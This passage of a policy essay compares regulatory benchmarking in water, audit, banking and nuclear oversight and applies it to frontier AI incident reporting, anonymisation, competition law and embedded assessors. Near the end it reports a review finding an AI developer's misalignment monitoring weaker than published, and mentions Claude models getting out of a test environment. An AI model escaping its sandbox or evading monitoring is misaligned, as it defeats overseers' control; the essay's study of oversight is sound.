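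Voluntary reporting can't support this kind of adjustment, because few companies report incidents regularly. According to CalMatters (2025), a Stanford University group that tracks AI transparency found that only three of the 13 companies it had studied did so.

### Water: keeping enough companies to compare

Other regulators have long compared small numbers of firms. The water companies of England and Wales are regional monopolies, and households can't switch to a cheaper one, so Ofwat, their economic regulator, has used each company's costs to judge what the others should spend. There were 39 companies after privatisation in 1989 and 17 by the 2019 price review, about ten of which also handled sewage.

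Ofwat adjusts its cost comparisons using statistical models that predict a company's costs from features it can't easily change, such as the number of properties it serves, how densely they are packed, how much pumping the land requires and how much treatment the water needs. It pools several years of data and averages over several models because no single model is clearly right. In 2019 it expected every company to match the fourth-best of the 17 on water. When four companies appealed, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) chose a less demanding benchmark, the level reached by the best quarter of companies, partly because errors in the models could make an ordinary company look inefficient.

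When two water companies propose to merge, British law requires the CMA to consider whether the merger would harm Ofwat's ability to compare companies. In 1996 the government blocked two rival bids for South West Water after an inquiry that considered the loss of a company to compare others against. When South West Water's owner, Pennon, bought Bristol Water in 2021, the CMA let the deal stand after Pennon agreed, among other things, to keep reporting Bristol's figures separately. Those figures are no longer independent, though, because the same managers now run both companies. The US telecoms regulator also considered the loss of a company for comparison in 1999, when the telephone company SBC bought its rival Ameritech, and approved the deal with conditions.

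A merger between two of six frontier developers would weaken a regulator's comparisons more than any one water merger weakened Ofwat's. Ordinary merger law is concerned with competition for customers, so it gives the regulator no grounds to object to the loss of a comparator. Even protecting the set of comparators may not be enough. In July 2025 a government-appointed commission on the water industry, led by the former central banker Jon Cunliffe, recommended relying less on statistical benchmarking and more on supervisors who know each company. The government said it would abolish Ofwat and create a new regulator.

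### Audits: a dozen files a year

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, inspects the largest accounting firms every year (six or seven in recent years) and publishes the results by name. Inspectors grade a sample of each firm's audits, and the headline figure is the share that need no more than limited improvement.

The samples are small, often between about ten and thirty audits per firm. In the 2024 results, the accounting firm BDO's share of good audits fell from 69% to 38%, which is a drop from roughly nine good audits to five in samples of about 13 a year. If BDO's work had been equally good in both years, chance would have produced a fall at least that large about one time in eight. Forvis Mazars had only about nine audits in its sample, so each one accounted for 11 percentage points.

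The FRC publicly acknowledges many of these problems, but newspapers still rank the firms. The FRC warns that year-to-year changes in results reflect the size, complexity and risk of the audits it selected and, given the sample sizes, don't by themselves show that a firm's quality has changed. It also picks audits partly because they look risky, so its sample isn't meant to represent a firm's ordinary work.

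An AI regulator could read many more files than this. If its inspectors graded 400 randomly chosen agent sessions at each developer, the margin of error on a 70% pass rate would be about 4.5 points, compared with about 25 points for 13 audits. The regulator would have to choose sessions at random within each type of use, because a sample drawn from the riskiest sessions would not show how firms compared.

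### Banks: the same question at the same time

The US Federal Reserve has asked the eight largest American banks the same questions at the same time, in what it calls horizontal reviews. Its examiners might ask each bank how it would raise cash during a panic, and then compare the answers. This removes some of the differences in timing and inspectors that make separate examinations hard to compare. Each bank learns its own rating, but the public sees only summary figures for the group.

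The Federal Reserve also runs an annual stress test and publishes each bank's results by name. It uses its own models to estimate how much every bank would lose in the same imagined severe recession. Banks hold different loans, just as AI developers have different customers, but the common scenario lets the Fed ask the same question of each. The test also has an absolute threshold, so all eight banks could fail if all were weak. Each must keep its core capital above 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets throughout the imagined recession.

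In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's stress test results over two years, because the capital requirements derived from them had moved too much from one year to the next. It also cautions that the test scenario is hypothetical and not a forecast.

This approach suits frontier AI well, since a regulator can give every developer the same staged incidents, decoy targets and improper instructions in the same week. A common test can't replace incident data, because it covers only dangers that the regulator thought of. But its results don't depend on who a developer's customers are, so a difference between two firms is much easier to interpret.

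### Grading the AI companies

The best-known comparison of AI companies uses expert judgement instead of incident rates. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Seven outside experts graded the companies, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

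The experts graded each company from A+ to F against absolute standards, not against the other companies, so the index does not depend on a norm calculated from nine firms. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Answered the institute's survey |
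|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

The wide gaps are probably real. Anthropic's score is twice Meta's, and no plausible change in the panel would reverse their order. Narrow gaps mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If five experts graded an area and one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter, its overall score would rise by 1 ÷ 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.03. That would have been enough to restore OpenAI's C+ or put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai.

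The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the index's 37 indicators. Another is endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025 that called for a ban on superintelligence. xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, didn't answer this one and fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies report about themselves.

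The French developer Mistral raised another objection, telling Axios that the index penalises companies whose model weights anyone can download, because their customers add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This is the mix-of-use problem again, and it is a fair complaint about tests of a model without those controls. The objection doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, since a company can publish a whistleblowing policy whatever it does with its weights. Z.ai also releases open models and scored more than twice as high.

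Axios also points out that several panel members share serious worries about advanced AI. Those worries could lower every company's grade but would not obviously favour one company over another. In response to the previous edition, OpenAI told The Independent that it tests its models rigorously with independent experts, and Google pointed to its Frontier Safety Framework. Neither response, as reported, disputed a particular grade.

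The Future of Life Institute (2026) deliberately names companies in its index, and its summary of the index states that it wants to create "reputational pressure" to offset commercial incentives. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting internal discussions at the companies. The grades don't yet reflect this. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one rose, four fell and three stayed the same, though two new indicators and a new panel member may account for some of the changes.

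### When an average names a firm

A regulator that doesn't want to name firms can publish an average, but with only six firms it is easy to work out an individual firm's rate. The six developers' rates average 16, so they add up to 96. If five of them also publish their own figures, anyone can subtract those from 96 and find that the sixth is 35. F's rate can also be worked out if F stops reporting and the regulator reissues the same quarter's average for the remaining five as 12.2. Those five rates add up to 61, and 96 − 61 is again 35.

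National statistical offices have rules against this, because they publish totals for industries with only a few firms. The simplest is a minimum number of contributors, often three. With two, each firm could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. A minimum isn't enough when one firm dominates, so many offices add a rule known as the p-percent rule. It withholds a total if

total − largest − second largest < p% of the largest

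Suppose six developers had 800, 120, 30, 25, 15 and 10 incidents, a total of 1,000. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 120 and conclude that the largest had at most 880, which is 10% above the true figure. With p set at 15, the left side of the rule is 80 and the right side is 120, so the office would withhold the total. Offices often keep p secret because knowing it would help someone work backwards.

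If the office withholds one entry from a table that lists incidents by type of use and gives a grand total, a reader can recover it by subtraction, so the office has to withhold a second one. With six firms and several types of use, it could have to withhold most of a table.

California will face this problem within weeks. Its Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the office must also produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about these incidents, beginning on 1 January 2027. The section sets no minimum number of contributors and has no rule for a dominant firm. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public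 safety or national security, which would let officials withhold a revealing figure. The yearly report goes to the legislature and the governor, and the law exempts the incident reports themselves from public records requests.

Few companies may have anything to report under California's AI safety law because its reach is narrow. Pho writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the law did not apply to a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called that a mistake. If the first summary describes two incidents, and journalists have already covered one of them, removing company names will protect nobody. A statistical office would refuse to publish a total based on two firms, but California's office must produce a report every year. It could best protect companies by combining several years or describing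 types of failure without dates.

The summary also can't provide a peer norm, because the incident form collects the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but not the number of sessions. New York will produce a similar summary from 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting California's law into practice, concludes that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. To support a baseline, that information has to include exposure by type of use.

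### What competition law allows

Exposure is also the figure companies have most reason to keep private, because the number of unattended sessions a developer runs shows how well its newest product is selling. A fair comparison therefore needs more commercially sensitive data than a misleading one that leaves exposure out.

Exchanging information with competitors isn't automatically illegal under American antitrust law. Courts ask whether the exchange is likely to help the firms coordinate prices, output or quality. The legal risk is higher for current figures and future plans than for old results, for one firm's figures than for averages, and for private exchanges than for published ones. It is also higher in markets with few sellers, such as frontier AI.

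In 1996 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued policy statements for health care, promising not to challenge surveys of prices and wages that met certain conditions, except in extraordinary circumstances. A third party had to run the survey, and the data that participants saw had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each statistic, none could account for more than 25% of it, and nobody could be able to identify a provider's own figures. For years, companies in other industries also used these conditions as a rule of thumb.

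Six AI developers would meet the minimum of five but probably fail the 25% test, since one or two companies are likely to run well over a quarter of all sessions. The guideline no longer protects anyone, and no new minimum has replaced it. The Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023 and the Federal Trade Commission that July, after officials argued that modern software can extract sensitive information even from old or combined data.

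European law treats small groups similarly. In 1992 the European Commission prohibited an exchange in which eight tractor makers, with almost 90% of the British market, received detailed figures on one another's sales. The makers had not agreed on prices, but the Commission objected that in such a concentrated market each firm could see exactly what its rivals were doing. The EU's courts upheld the decision.

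Safety figures are less closely tied to prices than tractor sales are, but cooperation on safety can also lead to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their argument that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination happened on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

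The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement, not just that they expressed the same opinion. They accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and wrote that the government should mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them.

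A regulator that orders every developer to report its incidents and sets the threshold itself is taking the kind of action the plaintiffs accept. If six developers privately shared their incident rates and agreed that none of them would release a model until its rate fell below 10 per million, that would be much closer to what the lawsuit describes, even if 10 were an excellent threshold.

### Who should see the figures

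That leaves three ways to handle developers' figures.

| Who sees each firm's figures | Competition-law risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the regulator | Low, since firms report under a legal duty and not to each other | Outsiders can't check the comparison or the adjustments |
| A neutral collector, which returns averages | Moderate, and higher if the firms run the collector | Six firms are too few to hide in an average |
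| Everyone, by name | Low for past incidents, higher for product plans and detailed sales | A firm that looks hard for incidents may look bad |

California already collects some reports confidentially. According to the Cal OES (state emergency services office) page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers submit incident reports through a secure portal, and large developers also send summaries, every three months by default, of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A regulator with data from all six firms could adjust for type of use and tell F privately where it stands, as the Federal Reserve does with banks. But customers and researchers would have to trust the regulator's judgment that the six were safe enough.

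In aviation, pilots and controllers report near misses to NASA, a neutral collector that removes identifying details before publishing the reports and has no power to punish anyone. So many people send reports that a single one is hard to trace. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes the policy goal and the reporter's anonymity among seven choices a designer has to make. If the goal is to learn how agents fail, anonymous descriptions may be enough, but they can't support a ranking.

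The closest thing frontier AI has to a collector is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the practical details of the agreement unclear. The forum belongs to the companies it would be comparing, so it would be a poor judge of them. Early warnings about a rival's capabilities are also more commercially sensitive than last year's incidents.

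Publishing by name is the best of the three options for a group this small, provided that the regulator collects and adjusts the data first. It avoids promising anonymity that readers could undo with arithmetic, and the NRC already publishes every reactor's indicator values. The regulator could release each developer's incident count, adjusted rate, margin of error and detection rate, and keep exact session numbers and unreleased products confidential. The detection rate is the most important to publish, because otherwise F would look worse for finding 70% of its incidents and A would look better for finding only 20%. Publishing a rounded adjusted rate instead of the raw rate would also stop readers from using the incident count to calculate the number of sessions.

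Under current law, neither California nor New York could do this from its incident reports, because both states require summaries that leave out the names. Delaying publication would ease the commercial objection, but a three-month delay is longer than OpenAI's top models have lasted on average in 2026. The public would usually read about a model after its successor had arrived, so the figure would be more useful as a record of the company than as a warning about the model.

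## What can watch a firm when an indicator has no baseline?

A regulator that has no baseline for an indicator can send inspectors to the firm instead of using it. The NRC did this for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would work inside their companies. Inspectors can find faults that no indicator would show, but their conclusions are harder to compare between firms or from year to year.

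### Two reactors without an average

Vogtle's Units 3 and 4 are AP1000s, a Westinghouse design with mostly passive safety systems, which cool the reactor in an emergency by gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. At older reactors, the NRC tracks backup systems with the index it adopted in 2006, which compares each system's failures and time out of service with an industry baseline. That baseline draws on decades of records, and passive systems had no comparable record.

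NRC staff looked for a substitute indicator for the AP1000 reactor. Its ordinary, non-safety systems add so little to its risk that an indicator based on them would almost always stay Green. The staff also considered an indicator based on failures of the valves that the passive systems rely on. According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations*, these valves would operate so rarely that a few extra uses, or a revision of the plant's risk model, could change the result by several orders of magnitude. In an invented example, a type of valve that normally fails once in 1,000 attempts operates six times in three years. Its measured failure rate would be zero with no failures and 17% with one, about 170 times the true rate. The NRC could have asked experts to set a threshold, as it had for emergency drills, but no threshold would be meaningful for such an unstable number.

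In September 2018 the staff gave the commissioners three options and recommended the one that changed least. It would drop the index without a replacement and rely on inspections and the existing count of safety system functional failures. The staff would reconsider new indicators once the reactors had run long enough to supply data. The other 12 indicators, including unplanned scrams, needed only small changes. The NRC's *Recommendations for Modifying the Reactor Oversight Process* (2020) shows that all four commissioners approved the recommendation, the first in December 2018 and the last in February 2020. Inspectors would check fewer items, because an AP1000 has fewer parts that matter to risk. They would do more of the work during refuelling shutdowns, since many of those parts are inside the containment building.

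The functional failures indicator was the best at identifying Watch List plants in the 1990s, but those plants depended on active equipment such as pumps. Commissioner Magwood pointed out in 2014 that most failures operators report under this indicator involve active equipment, so it might produce no meaningful data for a passive plant.

The staff expected to need three years of operating data before assessing certain changes. Chairman Svinicki thought waiting that long could delay useful adjustments, and the commissioners ordered the staff to report what they had learned in each of the first three annual reviews. Three years is also short for measuring rare failures. Two reactors accumulate six reactor-years in that time, so even if a system never failed, its true failure rate could be as high as one failure every two reactor-years (3 ÷ 6, at 95% confidence).

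### How serious is a fault?

Commissioner Caputo voted for the plan but worried about how inspectors would grade faults. The NRC normally grades a fault by how much it raises the modelled risk of core damage. For AP1000 faults that the risk models don't cover, the staff planned a "structured qualitative assessment tool", a set of written questions for judging seriousness without a number. Caputo feared that the staff would rely on it too heavily, at the expense of measurable data, and wanted any significant revision of the guidance to need the commissioners' approval.

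The NRC's commissioners had already debated this in 2014. An AP1000 reactor starts with such a low risk of core damage that its operator could use up much of the extra safety through faults that still counted as Green. NRC staff proposed adding qualitative measures to the risk calculations. All five commissioners rejected this in *Recommendations for Risk-Informing the Reactor Oversight Process for New Reactors* (2014), and Chairman Macfarlane wrote that it would make the process less predictable and add "significant subjectivity". They allowed qualitative judgement only for events that the plant's risk model left out.

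The ACRS had favoured an alternative, relative risk, which would measure a new reactor against its own low starting risk. Commissioner Apostolakis said the choice depended on whether oversight was meant to keep a plant as safe as it was when the NRC licensed it or to check it against absolute safety goals. He chose the goals, partly because a relative standard could give owners less reason to build safer plants. AI regulators face the same choice. If a developer releases an unusually safe model and its successors become less safe, comparing each model with its predecessor will show the decline, but an absolute threshold will not show it until a model crosses the threshold.

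### The first years at Vogtle

Outsiders have learned little from the reviews that the commissioners ordered. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment for Calendar Year 2022* (2023) covered five months of the new regime and contained no lessons, because Unit 3 did not start its first chain reaction until 6 March 2023. Unit 4 came under the same regime in July 2023 but stayed shut down for the rest of that year, so inspectors had few chances to check it.

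In January 2025, the NRC staff asked to skip the annual reports for 2024 and 2025 because a review required by Congress would achieve the same aims (*Proposed Suspension of Some Staff Self-Assessment Activities*). The commissioners agreed. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2024* (2025), a short memo that replaced the third review, doesn't mention Vogtle, and neither does the following year's memo. The staff's plan to learn from the new reactors had depended on the annual reports.

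The inspectors learned more from two shutdowns in 2024. One indicator the NRC kept counts complicated scrams, which are shutdowns that are harder than usual for operators to manage. The agency had adapted it to the AP1000 in 2021. On 8 July, debris in a valve cut the supply of water to Unit 3's steam generators. The reactor shut down, and the passive cooling system came on and cooled it so fast that further safety systems started. On 17 September, while the reactor was at full power, a fuse failed and switched on the same cooling system. Two complicated scrams in one quarter turned the indicator White.

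According to the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3* (2025), the main cause was an overly conservative design that started the cooling system when the reactor didn't need it. The two events together raised the modelled risk of core damage by less than 1 in 10 million, so the White result was a false alarm as a measure of danger. This was less than a hundredth of the 1-in-100,000 rise that guided the line between White and Yellow for ordinary scrams.

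It was still useful, because it led to an inspection that found faults in how the company managed known problems. Sanmen Unit 1, an AP1000 in China, had shut down in April 2022 after the same kind of fuse failed. Vogtle's operator, Southern Nuclear, knew about that failure but did not follow all of the supplier's advice, which included replacing or X-raying the fuses. After the September shutdown, it found the same defect in several other fuses. Southern Nuclear had also known since 2015 that a feedwater valve could cause trouble. In 2022 it raised the minimum flow through the pump involved from 5,000 to 8,000 gallons a minute without checking whether operators would still have time to reduce power by hand. Permanent fixes for both problems were on the way, but the inspectors judged the interim precautions weak.

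The NRC returned Unit 3 to normal oversight on 20 March 2025, six months after the second shutdown. As of September 2025, a proposal to modify the indicator for the AP1000 was still awaiting review.

### Microreactors: report more or be inspected more

The NRC expects to face the same lack of data with microreactors, small reactors that companies plan to build in factories. Congress told the agency in 2024 to develop a way to oversee them. The NRC's *Oversight and Inspection Strategies for Microreactors During Operational Phase* (2025) is a staff discussion paper, not an official position.

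Under the NRC's proposal, operators would choose whether to report indicators, as reactor operators do now. The NRC would check the figures of those that took part, and good results could justify less inspection. Operators that declined could face more frequent and broader inspections. Inspectors would probably not live near each site, but they might visit a sample of the sites and a control centre that runs many reactors remotely.

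The staff would adjust the amount of inspection as experience accumulates, though how much they could adjust it would depend largely on how standardised the reactors are. If fifty identical units run for a year, the NRC gains fifty reactor-years of experience with one design, but much of that experience won't transfer if each site has its own modifications. The staff also suggested agreeing on a common set of data with regulators abroad, which would enlarge the sample.

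A regulator could offer AI developers the same bargain, but it should be slower to reduce inspections. The staff said that significant changes in technology would limit the use of past experience, and a new top model every two months is that kind of change. A developer could more reasonably earn lighter inspection of what it keeps from one model to the next, such as its test environments and monitoring. The bargain also needs an authority with the power to inspect companies that decline to report, but companies have so far admitted outsiders by agreement.

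### Assessors inside AI companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and likened them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. The table compares these arrangements with the NRC's resident inspectors at reactors.

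| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Government employees, with 116 posts in 2023 | Six METR staff | Four outside organisations |
| Access | Set by federal regulation | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Publication | The NRC publishes inspection reports, apart from sensitive material | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
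| Power to require changes | The NRC can increase inspection and take enforcement action | None | None |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. The agreed scope of an evaluation can matter as much as the right to publish. At Vogtle, the inspectors started with a failed fuse and ended with a warning from China that the operator had only partly followed. An assessor whose agreement covered only model testing might have had to stop before examining how the company handled warnings.

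Even narrow redactions can matter a great deal. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace left readers to trust METR's judgement of evidence they couldn't see, although METR could at least say that the evidence existed.

### A verdict without a number

METR published an example of such a judgement on 20 October 2026. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. No company has a record of such catastrophes from which to calculate a normal rate, so METR had to weigh Anthropic's arguments and evidence.

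METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. A more capable successor would therefore remove the main reason for this verdict, even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

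METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring result from such methods carries little information. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high, and that the company's methods report "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. If they also report "low" 60% of the time when it is high, a "low" result reduces the assessor's suspicion only to 6.6%:

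(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.066

If the methods missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same result would reduce the suspicion to 1.2%. The assessor could estimate the miss rate by planting problems for the company to find, such as a model deliberately trained to misbehave, but this requires inside access.

### The case for supervision

METR can examine a firm but can't order it to do anything. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervisors who can do both, as bank regulators can. These public servants would read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings, then use their own judgement about whether to act. They might begin with informal advice, and later delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. The law would require companies to accept supervision before carrying out certain activities, such as training a model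 above a set amount of computing power.

He mainly argues that governments don't yet know which rules to write. Detailed rules for a fast-moving technology soon go out of date, and the most serious risks are still speculative. A government can therefore gain expertise and early warning first, then tighten control later if the evidence justifies it. Supervisors would also see what companies do with unreleased models. A company that shares information freely can expect lighter treatment, which gives it a reason to be open.

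The small number of developers strengthens his case. Six firms are too few to establish a peer norm, but supervisors could get to know each one well. Placing twenty supervisors at each firm would take 120 people, about as many as the NRC's 116 resident posts, which were spread over 54 sites.

Wills cites nuclear power as a field where supervision is well established, but the strongest objection to discretionary supervision also comes from that field. The NRC adopted indicators after critics found its Watch List subjective and unpredictable. Wills accepts that supervisors may act arbitrarily or leave companies unsure how to comply, but thinks careful design can contain these dangers. The NRC kept its inspectors after 2000 but tied most of their judgements to written criteria, which suggests that discretion works better when supervisors have to explain their decisions in a standard form.

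Even with criteria, inspectors' standards can drift. The average number of Green findings fell by about 1.5 per site each year from 2015 to 2020, then rose for two years to 6.8 in 2022. NRC staff attributed the fall mainly to inspectors applying risk information more consistently when deciding what to write up, so it would have been misleading to read it as a trend in safety. One remedy is to have a second person repeat the judgement. For 2017, an independent auditor found all of the NRC's more serious gradings reasonable and justifiable.

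### Cost, expertise and closeness

Supervising a new technology takes a lot of work. By the end of 2022, NRC inspectors had spent about 51,500 hours on direct inspection during construction of the Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors. A government could pay for the same effort at six AI developers, but finding people to do it would be harder.

The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report* describes how the agency's western regional office struggled to staff its resident inspector posts in 2023. Fifteen of the 26 posts gained or lost an inspector that year. The office advertised the senior post at Arkansas Nuclear One four times, twice with a 50% relocation bonus, and had few or no applicants each time. New inspectors typically need one to two years of training. Of the ten people who left the region's trainee programme that year, only three became resident inspectors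 in the region. Across the agency, the number of sites with an inspector in post less than 90% of the time fell from 16 in 2023 to seven in 2025.

When hiring, an AI regulator would probably have less trouble with location, since several of the leading developers are in or near San Francisco, but more trouble with pay. Wills suggests that the chance to serve the public and make real decisions will attract some talented people. That is plausible for a few dozen supervisors, but they would also have to keep up with new models, and most of the models covered in a two-year training programme would be replaced before it ended. Former employees of the developers would arrive better prepared but have closer ties to the firms they judge.

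Inspectors who work at one company for years may come to see things as its managers do. To prevent this, the NRC requires each resident inspector to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and managers review every inspector's objectivity annually. In 2023 only 2 of the 116 resident posts missed the visit. Keeping up the visits depends on steady funding, however, and the NRC's measure of them turned Red in 2025 after a government shutdown. AI supervisors who rotated between developers would stay more independent and could compare practices, as METR's staff may be able to do at Anthropic and OpenAI. But they would know the secrets of competing developers, and Wills warns that supervisors' access could make them a target for hackers.

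Private assessors also have a reason to be gentle, because a company can decline to renew their access, although METR's October review shows that an assessor can still be blunt. A legal right of access would remove this pressure.

### What an inspector can write down now

If inspectors record their judgements in a form that can be counted, those judgements can later become a baseline. Six kinds of entry would be especially useful.

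| Entry | Example | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Every check, including those that found nothing | 400 agent sessions read, 3 problems found | A rate instead of a list of problems |
| Hours spent and the inspector's name | 60 hours, inspector 4 | Separating changes in the firm from changes in the inspection |
| Exact model version, tools and type of use | Snapshot of 17 November, unattended coding | Matching old results with similar new ones |
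| The evidence itself | Full log of the session | Regrading old cases when definitions change |
| Dates of each warning and each fix | Warned 3 March, fixed 20 May | A measure of the company that outlasts its models |
| A forecast with a probability | 10% chance of a serious incident next quarter | Testing the inspector's judgement |

Inspection findings, like scrams, need to be measured against exposure, which here means hours of inspection. If inspectors find seven problems in 2,000 hours and the regulator then cuts their hours by 38%, as the NRC has planned for its baseline inspections, they will find only about four at the same rate. If the count were reported without the hours, the firm would seem to have improved.

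The dates of warnings and responses are probably the easiest record to turn into a baseline, since every developer receives warnings whatever model it is running. In nuclear power, Vogtle's second shutdown came 29 months after the fuse failure at Sanmen. Inspectors could ask each AI developer how long it took to check its own test environments after Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got out of one. With six developers, ten such warnings a year would give sixty comparable figures. These would still come from only six firms, but each firm's record would be long enough to show whether it was getting slower.

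The forecasts could be used to test the inspectors. If the inspectors gave each of six developers a 10% chance of a serious incident in each quarter, they would make 48 forecasts in two years and should expect about five incidents. The probability of ten or more would be about 2% if the forecasts were right, but more than 90% if the true chance were 30%. The calculation treats the forecasts as independent, so a fault shared by several developers would weaken the test.
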